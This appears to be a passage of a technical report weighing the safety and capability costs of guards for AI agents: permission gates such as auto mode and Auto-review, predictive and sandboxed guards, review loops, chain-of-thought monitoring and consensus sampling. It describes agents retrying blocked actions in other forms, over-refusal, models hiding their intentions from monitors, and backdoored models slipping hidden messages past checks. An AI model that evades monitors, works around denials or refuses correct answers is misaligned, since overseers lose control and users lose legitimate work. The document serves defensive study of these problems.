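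Like Anthropic's weapons filter, the classifier is a cascade, with a quick first check that leans towards blocking and a slower second check that reasons about whatever the first flagged. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two checks together blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones, because the second check can only overturn the first one's blocks.

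Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar gate called Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A separate agent reviews only the requests that would otherwise have needed a person's approval. These include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person would have seen three requests instead of 720, which is roughly the 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports.

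| Gate | What the company tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox, from OpenAI's staff | 0.9% denied |
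| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent overreaching | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of those reported, but it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

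A few of the denials counted in OpenAI's 0.9% were probably right, so the figure isn't quite a false positive rate. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer with users' own approvals, and people who approve nearly everything will have approved some things they shouldn't have. The figure also covers only requests to leave the sandbox. Auto-review denied 0.07% of all 10,000 actions in the illustration.

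Like CaMeL, a gate adds less protection when the agent already resists attacks. Anthropic commissioned a test with 72 prompt-injection scenarios. Attacks on Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no gate and 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. Against the latest Claude models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without auto mode, and none succeeded with it.

### How errors add up over a long task

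The chance of a wrong block grows with the length of a task, as it did for the filter that checked every step, but an agent that can find another route loses fewer tasks. Let f be the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks, n the number of actions, and r the share of wrong blocks after which the agent finds another route. If the errors are independent of one another, then:

share of tasks with at least one wrong block = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

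share of tasks lost to a wrong block = 1 − (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

If a gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and every block ends the task, it will stop about 55% of 200-action tasks (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). If the agent finds another route after nine out of ten blocks, the effective error rate falls to 0.04% per action, and the gate stops only about 8% of tasks.

| Actions in the task | At least one wrong block | Lost if the agent recovers from half | Lost if it recovers from nine in ten |
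|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 200 | 55% | 33% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 86% | 33% |

Recovery therefore matters as much as accuracy. Raising r from 50% to 90% helps as much as cutting the share of harmless actions the classifier blocks to a fifth. Nobody has published a good estimate of r for wrong blocks alone. Codex recovers from more than half of its denials, but that figure includes correct denials, and Anthropic says only that Claude usually finds an alternative. "Lost" is also too strong a word when a user is there to approve the action by hand.

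Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* provides a rough check from outside the company. At Gusto, which makes payroll software, about 10% of session transcripts included a denial. If the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, as in Anthropic's test, those errors alone would cause a denial in about 10% of sessions with just 26 checked actions each. Some of Gusto's denials were presumably correct, so either its sessions are short or the gate makes fewer mistakes there than in the test.

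Missed dangerous actions also add up, and the agent can't undo them by finding another route. Trying other routes after a block can even make a miss more likely. Suppose the gate misses 17% of dangerous actions and a blocked agent tries two more versions of the same action. If the three decisions were independent, the chance that at least one version got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real chance is lower because a classifier will usually treat similar commands alike, but an agent shouldn't get unlimited attempts. Claude Code returns control to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex also stops after repeated denials.

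### What a denial should tell the agent

Davidovich and colleagues' agents didn't know about the restrictions and saw only ordinary errors, such as a refused connection. They almost always kept trying until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked actions. Explaining the restrictions might have helped, since an agent that knows a connection will never work has no reason to keep trying it, but the researchers didn't test this.

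Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They kept a guard's decisions to allow or block actions but replaced its explanations with unrelated text. The agent's safety score rose by 3.46 points, but its task completion score fell by 10.49.

When a gate explains why it blocked an action, the agent can find a safer way to finish the task. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user gave it a command to update a database. The command would also have deleted three tables. The gate blocked it and explained that the database would shrink with no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the script that did the update, which left the tables intact.

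A denial should therefore state which limit the action crossed and what harm it would have done, and suggest a safer route if there is one. It should also tell the agent not to try the same operation in another form, as Anthropic's gate and the one from Wu and colleagues both do. If there is no safe route, the most useful instruction is to ask the user, which saves the hours that agents otherwise spend on workarounds.

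### Guards that predict what an action will do

Some actions look harmless but do damage later. A predictive guard tries to catch these by using a language model, called a world model in this role, to predict an action's consequences. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four models as agents in two settings, office-style computer work and simulated household chores. Each agent worked without predictions, then with a predictor that it could consult or ignore, and then with a compulsory guard that checked its actions and made it revise any that looked too risky. The table shows the change relative to working without predictions, in points out of 100.

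| Agent | Office safety, optional | Office safety, compulsory | Office completion, compulsory | Chores done safely, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −3.41 | +8.29 | −1.22 | −0.62 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +0.61 | +2.69 | +0.09 | +12.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −1.87 | +10.09 | −8.43 | −7.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.61 | +5.78 | −4.66 | −1.50 |

Optional predictions made two of the four agents less safe at office work. One reason seems to be false reassurance. In some recorded runs, an agent had already prepared a risky action and took a prediction of zero risk as confirmation, without checking further. In office work, the agents changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but the rate at which an unsafe action became a safe one was between 0% and 20%.

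The compulsory guard made all four agents safer in the office tasks, but while GPT-5.6 Terra's safety score rose by 5.78 points, its completion score fell by 4.66. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the violations would have done. In the household tasks, the same kind of guard reduced the share of chores that three of the four agents completed safely. Running with a guard took 6.3 times as many tokens as running without one in the office tasks, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

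A higher safety score doesn't show that the predictions were accurate. When Zhao and colleagues reversed them, so that the guard treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, above the 85.1 it got with the real predictions. Its completion score fell to 13.7, and an agent that can do so little has few chances to break rules.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a compulsory predictive guard. On OS-Harm, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, the share of tasks that complied with the safety policies rose from 87% to 99%, and the share completed from 22% to 35%. On WASP, the prompt-injection test from the previous section, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%.

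Several differences probably explain the contrast. On WASP, a guard that stops planted instructions from diverting the agent improves both safety and completion, as Prudentia did. On Zhao and colleagues' office tasks, the agents had much less room to improve, because they already scored between 84 and 90 on completion without help. Besides looking for danger, SafePred treats any step away from the user's goal as a violation, including pointless repetition, and helps the agent rewrite its plan. On tasks with delayed risks, the agent completed 22.7% without a guard, but only 20.5% when the researchers removed SafePred's help with planning and 15.9% when they removed its advice about individual steps.

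SafePred's agent was also an old model, GPT-4o, and a separate, probably stronger model, Qwen3-Max, advised it as the predictor. Results depended heavily on the predictor. The two best raised completion on OS-Harm to 35% and 38%, while the other four left it between 19% and 24%. Changing the predictor isn't enough by itself, though. Zhao and colleagues tried two others with Qwen3.5-27B and still found lower safety when the agent could choose whether to consult the predictor, and lower completion when it had to.

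SafePred used almost twice as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took three times as long. To show that the guard adds capability for the same compute, Chen and colleagues would have to compare SafePred with Qwen3-Max doing the tasks itself, or with GPT-4o using the extra tokens to plan. Their results still show that a weak agent works better and more safely with a good adviser, which is useful if a company has to use the weak agent.

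### Running the command first

A gate can sometimes run a computer command in isolation and observe its effects instead of predicting them. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records which files the command changes and what it tries to send. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and explains why.

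The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Judges the conversation and command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Also predicts the effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
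| Also observes the effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented slightly more harm than observation but blocked most of the harmless twins, because a model tends to refuse a tool when it can't be sure what the tool does. Observation removed that uncertainty at a cost of $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same gate without it. But observation works only for effects that stay inside the copy. Nobody can take back an email or a payment after a trial run, so the system has to disconnect the network first. A command may also behave differently the next time it runs. A theorem covered later addresses how far anyone can trust a monitor that sees every action.

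### Which alternative to compare with

A gate usually makes an agent less useful than it would be unsupervised. On SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks with realistic dangers, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed safely from 57.4% to 48.6%. Most of the difference came from the agent refusing or pausing to ask the user. Some of those responses were right, because SABER includes requests that the agent shouldn't carry out as worded.

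In the same test, Claude Code's auto mode had harmful outcomes on 14.8% of tasks and completed 44.0% safely. Those figures aren't a fair measure of the product, since Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as both agent and classifier. The agent also ran inside Claude Code's software, unlike the ungated agent, so the gate may not have caused the whole difference in completion rates.

As Kolluri and colleagues argued about designs like CaMeL, the comparison changes when the alternative is a person who approves every risky action. In OpenAI's illustration, 7.2% of actions needed approval, so a 200-action task would stop about 14 times. If the user starts it in the evening and goes to bed, the agent will wait at the first prompt until morning. With Auto-review, three actions in 10,000 need a person, and about 94% of such tasks would finish without one. The base model is no better at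 programming, but the system can now do overnight work that it couldn't do under manual approval. That is a gain in capability on a fixed budget if the budget includes people's time.

Anthropic's figures are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes. These users may already have been more productive, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality.

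The gate may well be safer than the person, too. In the experiment where testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the gate blocked 89%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The experiment is better evidence, because users in the real sessions chose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work.

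Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each request carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The default setting now matters more, because most people never change it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, so careful reviewers have to switch it off.

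They may not need to switch it off for everything. People in the experiment performed best when they had seen few prompts, and a gate that handles routine cases reduces how many they see. A company could let the gate approve or block ordinary commands and have a person review every change to a live system. That person would then see a handful of requests a day, nearly all worth reading.

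## Making a model think again: review steps and longer reasoning

While a permission gate decides whether an action may go ahead, a deliberation loop makes the model reconsider its action or answer, either by reasoning longer at the start or by reviewing a draft. This is attractive because a model that checks a plan for mistakes may also notice that the plan would hurt someone. A developer who adds the check to get better work would then get some safety too.

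In *System 2 Alignment*, Seth Herd, who writes about agents built from language models, proposes a review before every tool call and every change of goal. ("System 2" is psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking.) A fresh copy of the model compares the proposed step with written rules, and can stop the step or call in a person. Important decisions get more review than trivial ones, which keeps the average cost low. Herd expects developers to build such reviews anyway, because they want agents that waste less money and make fewer mistakes, so using the reviews for safety would take almost no extra development work. He doesn't claim to know that this will work for very capable agents, and says that even preliminary conclusions need more research.

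His argument about capability starts from the fact that an agent with a 90% chance of getting each of five subtasks right has only a 59% chance of completing all five. People finish long projects despite frequent mistakes because they catch many of them. If a review repairs half of the agent's failed subtasks, each subtask succeeds 95% of the time and the whole job 77% of the time. But if the same review also spoils one in twenty of the subtasks that were right, the whole job succeeds only 61% of the time, hardly better than with no review.

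In general, if a model is right with probability p, and a review spoils a share d of its right answers and repairs a share e of its wrong ones, then:

accuracy after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)e

If p is the chance that the model's first answer is right, e the chance that review corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that review changes a right answer to a wrong one, then review helps only if (1 − p)e is greater than pd. When the model is right half the time, e just has to be larger than d. When it is right 90% of the time, e has to be more than nine times d. Review therefore becomes harder to justify as the base model improves, unless the reviewer improves too.

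### Four ways to run the same model

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports one of the largest controlled tests of how scaffolds affect safety. David Gringras, a doctor, borrowed his methods from clinical trials and publicly registered his predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. He put 2,617 questions to six models in four set-ups, which gave 62,808 answers. The questions came from four tests. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The third test measures sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user has stated, and the fourth checks whether the model refuses the right requests.

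| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers, all tests | Right answers, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | The model answers once | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| Step-by-step loop (ReAct) | The model thinks, picks a next step and notes the result, up to five times | 72.1% | 82.8% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy revises up to twice | 72.2% | 87.4% |
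| Task splitting (map-reduce) | The model breaks the question into parts, answers them separately and merges the answers | 65.5% | 63.6% |

The step-by-step loop normally lets an agent use tools such as a search engine. Gringras left the tools out, so his result shows the effect of the extra reasoning but not what tools would add.

He had decided in advance to treat differences of up to two percentage points as negligible. The loop and the critic both stayed within that limit on average, while splitting the task lowered scores by 7.3 points. But the critic had large effects in both directions, which mostly cancelled out in the average. It raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.3 points but lowered the BBQ score by 11.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 9.7 points for DeepSeek V3.2. Over all four tests, Llama 4 gained 3.7 points from the critic and Mistral Large 2 lost 3.9.

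The gain on TruthfulQA is a gain in capability as well as safety, since the test rewards correct answers. But using the critic requires running the model at least twice, and Gringras didn't compare it with a plain model given the same computation. A smaller experiment of his suggests that step-by-step reasoning alone may provide much of the benefit with less computation. He asked five models to reason step by step before answering 200 questions, with no critic, and their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

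Gringras built his test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models he tested and got the highest safety scores. His main conclusions hold when he leaves Opus out. The tests cover only fairly mild kinds of harm, so they don't show whether a critic would stop a model from helping with a weapon.

### Why splitting the task cost so much

Most of the questions were multiple choice. When a model split one into parts, it included the answer options in at most 4% of the calls that worked on those parts. The other calls produced answers without the options, and the last step had to convert those answers into a letter choice.

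Gringras tested this explanation by passing the options to every call, using questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. This recovered 89% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 73% for Mistral, 64% for DeepSeek and 40% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the experiment, and Llama 4 had lost too little for a useful estimate. Llama's score fell further with the options restored, from 69.3% to 66.0%.

He concludes that the drop is mostly a measurement problem. In a separate comparison that kept the question format fixed, splitting the task typically changed scores by less than two points. But in the larger experiment, GPT-5.2 still scored 8.7 points below the plain model when every call had the answer options. The separate comparison had only 60 to 90 questions per test, so it could easily have missed a loss of that size in a single model.

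The lost options are good evidence that splitting a task doesn't change a model's values, but a scaffold that drops information can still make the output unsafe. Real requests seldom include lettered choices, but they often include conditions, which can be lost in the same way. If someone asks for a week of meals for a child with a nut allergy, and the prompt for Thursday's dinner leaves out the allergy, that dinner could contain nuts however careful the model is.

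Leaving information out can also help. In the sycophancy test, the models resisted the user's opinion 29.2% of the time when Gringras asked them directly. When the task was split into sub-questions, they resisted 35.5% of the time if the sub-questions left out the user's politics, values and opinions, and 24.5% if they included any of these. Opus 4.6 copied such details into half of its sets of sub-questions, and its resistance fell from 49.0% to 32.2%. Llama 4 copied them into a quarter of its sets, and its resistance rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Gringras hadn't planned this analysis and detected the details by matching text patterns, so the explanation is plausible but needs another test.

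Splitting the task also made some models refuse less. GPT-5.2 refused 57.2% of harmless requests when asked directly and 26.6% with the task split, a large improvement. But Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 88.1% to 62.3%, which is a change for the worse. Models may refuse less because each part of a request sounds milder than the whole. Raising a filter's threshold likewise reduces refusals of both harmless and harmful requests.

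### Telling a model to look for bias

Gringras then changed only the wording of the chain of review steps. The neutral version told the model to read carefully and leave a correct answer alone. Other versions told it to look for bias on BBQ, or for myths and misconceptions on TruthfulQA. The table gives the share of right answers on 300 questions from each test with the most strongly worded reviews.

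| Model | BBQ, no review | BBQ, neutral review | BBQ, bias review | TruthfulQA, no review | TruthfulQA, neutral review | TruthfulQA, misconception review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 89.3% | 79.7% | 90.7% | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | 91.0% | 79.0% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 91.7% |
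| Llama 4 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 87.7% | 69.0% | 79.3% | 87.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 83.7% | 79.7% | 90.0% |

Telling models to review for bias lowered every model's score on the bias test. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the study, Gringras makes the stronger claim that such a review "makes bias worse".

About half of the BBQ questions come with a passage that settles the answer. For example, police find stolen goods in one man's bag and nothing in another's, and the question is who stole them. In the other half, the passage leaves the matter open, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The whole loss was on the settled questions. Mistral lost 44 points on them, which accounts for its 22-point loss on the full test. Rather than giving more stereotyped answers, the models probably withheld answers that the evidence supported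 because naming a culprit looked like prejudice. This is the same kind of error as a filter's false positive. At least in the pilot study, the strongest wording encouraged this error by telling the model to consider the cautious answer.

Gringras attributes the contrast between the two tests to the models' starting scores, but these can't explain most of the table. He argues that a review overturns right answers where a model already does well and catches errors where it does badly. The formula above partly supports this, since a model with few wrong answers has little to gain from a review. But GPT-5.2 started at about the same level on both tests, then lost 13 points on one and gained three on the other. On BBQ, the model with the highest starting score lost the least and the one with the lowest lost the most.

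What the reviewer looks for explains more of the results. TruthfulQA answers are wrong when they repeat misconceptions, so looking for misconceptions helps the reviewer find errors. But when a BBQ question gives enough information to settle the answer, the right answer can still look biased. A reviewer looking for bias will therefore mostly find right answers and may make them wrong.

Adding an adjudicator can undo some of the damage. In a trial with DeepSeek on 150 BBQ questions, a bias checker wrongly overturned 29 answers. The adjudicator, which compared the original answer with the checker's objection, restored 26 of them and added no errors. The arrangement with the adjudicator scored 88.7%, and one without it scored 80.7%. DeepSeek scored 91.3% on the larger set of questions when it answered just once. The questions weren't the same, but it looks as if the developer would pay for three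 agents and get slightly worse answers than from one.

### Does longer reasoning make a model safer?

A model can also review its work within a single answer by reasoning longer before it replies. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gave early evidence that this helps against attacks. When o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned longer, the success rate of many attacks fell, often to nearly zero, although nobody had trained the models against those attacks. The most important exception was a test of harmful requests, where longer reasoning didn't reduce the success of an automated attacker. Some of those requests are acceptable in some circumstances, and a model can't determine its circumstances by thinking longer.

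In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in 12 smaller open models. They varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt also rose, from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models.

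The researchers' explanation is that the first two tests gave the model an explicit rule, such as to ignore instructions inside a document, and more reasoning gave it more chances to apply that rule. The harmful requests came with no such rule and were often ambiguous.

Longer reasoning helps models respond safely to harmful requests when the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers requests whose purpose has to be inferred. The share of safe responses rose from 7% at low reasoning effort to 60% and then 76% as effort increased. When the model failed at low effort, it had usually worked out what the request meant but hadn't recognised it as harmful.

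Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning makes models less safe on plainly harmful requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared fast and slow thinking in ten models that offer both, and slow thinking tended to be less safe when nobody was attacking the model. Recognizing an obviously harmful request takes no inference, so extra reasoning may only give the model more chances to find a reason to help.

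These findings fit together if longer reasoning mostly amplifies what the base model already has. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested that idea directly, across several models and types of attack, and found that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the model is already robust. The benefit OpenAI found faded against attackers who could use images or examine a model's internals, but *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that some of it returns against these attackers if the base model is robust enough.

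The length of the reasoning may also matter less than how it begins. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) notes that attacks may steer a model towards harm early in its reasoning, so that later reasoning does little good. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) tests a wrapper called SafeThink that corrects the first few steps. It allowed fewer successful attacks than the other methods compared, preserved the models' scores on a maths test and added little delay. If independent tests confirm this, a short correction at the start would be much more efficient than thousands of extra tokens.

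Longer reasoning also creates a risk if outsiders can read it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues point out that each extra token is another chance to reveal a secret. If each token independently had a 0.01% chance of doing so, 100 tokens would reveal the secret about 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time. When they counted planted instructions that appeared anywhere in the reasoning as failures, one model's robustness fell from about 90% to under 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. This count overstates the danger for prompt injection, because a model may write out a planted instruction in order to reject it. It is the right count for a password, which is leaked if it appears anywhere in reasoning that outsiders can read.

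### Paying to be able to read the reasoning

The developer can also benefit from reading the model's reasoning. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the reasoning a model writes before answering and look for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict such properties of a model's behaviour. In nearly every setting OpenAI tried, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor.

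OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor because more of its work appeared as readable text. But it also needed more computation, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax."

OpenAI uses the same term for a small loss of capability. Suppose a large model spends 10 units of computation on each token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A small model spends three units per token and needs 5,000 tokens, for a total of 15,000. The developer uses 50% more computation to get the same result in a more readable form. But the large model could have used those 15,000 units to reason for 1,500 tokens, and it would probably have done slightly better than the small one. The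 tax can therefore be measured as the extra computation the small model needs to match the large one, or as the capability lost by using the small model when both have the same computation budget.

By this report's standard, the small model is therefore safer and slightly weaker. The size of the loss in capability is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability only on science, maths and programming. It also left out waiting time, which could matter to users who have to wait for five times as many tokens.

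Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will be easy to monitor. OpenAI's models were very hard to monitor on one of its sycophancy tests. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that monitorability is consistently lower on harder tasks. Those are also the tasks whose answers people are least able to check themselves. OpenAI has committed to reporting monitorability for its future frontier reasoning models, so outsiders will be able to follow the trend.

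To keep a model's reasoning honest, developers may also have to give up training that rewards reasoning for looking good to a monitor, along with whatever capability that training would have added. In OpenAI's earlier paper *CoT Monitoring*, a little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but too much taught them to hide their intentions in the reasoning while they continued to cheat.

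A method that takes less compute is to ask the model a follow-up question after it answers, such as whether it did anything questionable, and then read its reasoning about that question. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this improved monitoring, most of all for models that had reasoned only briefly. Reading only the reply helped less, because the models revealed more in their reasoning. The developer can ask these questions only in suspicious cases, so most requests need no extra compute.

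### New information, or only a second pass

Experiments on 2023's language models found that they often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Gringras's neutral review is a fair test of whether that was still true in early 2026, because it had models recheck their answers without any outside feedback. The review lowered the average BBQ score across his six models by 0.7 points and left the average TruthfulQA score unchanged. GPT-5.2 did worse on both tests. Llama 4 gained 10.3 points on TruthfulQA, so Gringras's view that a neutral review does nothing isn't right for every model. Still, the 2023 finding had held up well for short questions.

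Training has also made models much better at correcting themselves. Herd quotes OpenAI's announcement of o1, in which the company says the model learned to recognise and correct its mistakes as it reasons. That skill is in the weights, so the base model has it before anyone adds a wrapper. It probably also leaves fewer errors for a wrapper to catch, since a second copy of a model that has already checked its work thoroughly will tend to miss the same errors.

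New information changes this. For example, the permission gate Caper blocked far fewer harmless commands once it could observe their effects instead of only predicting them. The improvement came from the added evidence, since the model was no better at judging. A failed software test or an exact checker helps a coding agent in the same way, by showing it that a particular answer is wrong.

A second pass can help even without new information. The misconception review added no facts, yet it raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score by 18.7 points. Llama must already have been able to produce many of those right answers, but needed a prompt to look for the right kind of mistake. The bias review on BBQ was just as specific but did harm, because it had the models look for something that was a poor sign of a wrong answer.

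A developer usually can't tell in advance which kind of review they have written, but they can find out with a small test. They can run the review on a few hundred questions with known answers, then count the wrong answers it corrects and the right answers it makes wrong. For Mistral's bias review, 300 questions were enough to reveal a loss of 22 points.

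## Requiring several models to agree: consensus sampling

A second copy of a model tends to miss the errors the first copy made, so a developer might ask several different models instead. The simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right 89.6% of the time.

Voting is meant to improve accuracy, and it works best when answers are short enough to match exactly, which two essays or long programs almost never do. Voting also wasn't designed for a group in which one model may have been sabotaged. Such a model could hide a security hole in a program, or a stolen credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture, and inspecting the output may never reveal it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method for such groups that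 makes the group nearly as safe as its safest members, even though nobody knows which members those are.

The method relies on a language model's ability to compute how likely it would have been to write any given text, including text from another model. If several models would have given an answer with similar probability, the answer probably doesn't come from one model's hidden purpose.

### The algorithm

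The developer has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and chooses a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, a randomly chosen model writes a candidate answer, and all k models compute the probability that they would have given it. The system then accepts the candidate with probability:

average of the s smallest probabilities / average of all k probabilities

If it rejects the candidate, it starts another round. After R failed rounds it abstains. Here is how the rule treats three candidates when k = 3 and s = 2:

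| Probabilities from the three models | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.1 | 0.133 | 75% |
| 0.4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.133 | 0% |

Probabilities for real answers are far smaller, but only their ratio matters.

The system never returns an answer that only one model would give (the last row), whether that answer is a harmful one from the sabotaged model or a brilliant one. If the other two models would each give the brilliant answer 4% of the time, the system returns it in 4% of rounds, no matter how much more often the first model would give it.

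Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a model that is much better than the others could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency adopted. It looked like the best-designed option at the time, but years later it turned out to contain a National Security Agency backdoor.

### The safety guarantee

Let U be any set of harmful answers, and let q(U) be the chance that the whole system returns one of them. Rank the k models by their own chance of giving an answer in U, and write p₍ᵢ₎(U) for the i-th lowest. The safety theorem is:

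q(U) ≤ R × (1/s) × (p₍₁₎(U) + … + p₍ₛ₎(U))

The system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The chance that a round outputs a given answer is the chance that the answer comes up as a candidate times the chance that the system accepts it. In that product, the average over all k models cancels, which leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. An unsafe model can give a harmful answer any probability, but it can't push the average of the s smallest above the average for the safe models. Each further round adds at most the same risk.

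So if two of three models are safe and each gives a harmful answer once in a million times, a ten-round system gives one at most ten times in a million, even if the third model's answers are always harmful. Nobody has to define harm in advance or identify the unsafe model. The theorem also limits hidden messages, because the unsafe models can control at most log₂(R + 1) bits of an answer. With ten rounds that is about 3.5 bits, far too few for a card number. But leaks can add up over many answers, and the theorem guarantees nothing if fewer than s models are safe. Consensus sampling is also more useful against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

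### The bound on abstention

Whether the system answers at all depends on how much the safe models overlap. For a set J of models, the overlap is:

Δ(J) = the sum, over all possible answers y, of the smallest probability that any model in J gives to y

It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never give the same answer. Let a = k − s be the number of models that may be unsafe. If more than half of the models are safe (s > k/2), then for any set S of s models:

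chance of abstaining ≤ (1 − Δₐ(S)/s)ᴿ

Here Δₐ(S) is the largest overlap among any a + 1 of the models in S. With k = 3 and s = 2, that is the overlap between the two safe models. The unsafe model can give zero probability to everything they write, but the average of the two smallest probabilities still includes one from a safe model, so the unsafe model can't block answers the safe models agree on. Without a safe majority, the safety theorem still holds, but the unsafe models may be able to make the system abstain every time.

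If the two safe models overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% after ten rounds and just under 10% after 22. If they overlap by only 0.001, getting the bound down to 10% takes about 4,600 rounds. More rounds also weaken the safety guarantee, because the permitted risk is multiplied by R. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method with the same abstention rate has a better worst-case guarantee.

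### Why language models overlap so little

Two models can give the same recipe and still have no overlap, because one always begins with "Sure" and the other with "Certainly". Longer answers have more places for such differences, and the overlap between ordinary models may shrink exponentially with length.

The method is much better suited to short, constrained answers. If one safe model approves an action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, their overlap is 0.9, with 0.8 from approval and 0.1 from refusal. Consensus sampling might therefore work well for a permission gate that outputs only yes or no. For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the answer using short hints from the large ones. This should increase overlap, but the small model may not be able to use the hints fully.

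Consensus sampling also takes more computation than running one model. In each round, one model writes an answer and all k models score it, so even an answer accepted in the first round can take up to k times the computation of a single model. Scoring finished text is usually faster than writing it. In the example with an overlap of 0.2, a system limited to 22 rounds could need about nine on average per request.

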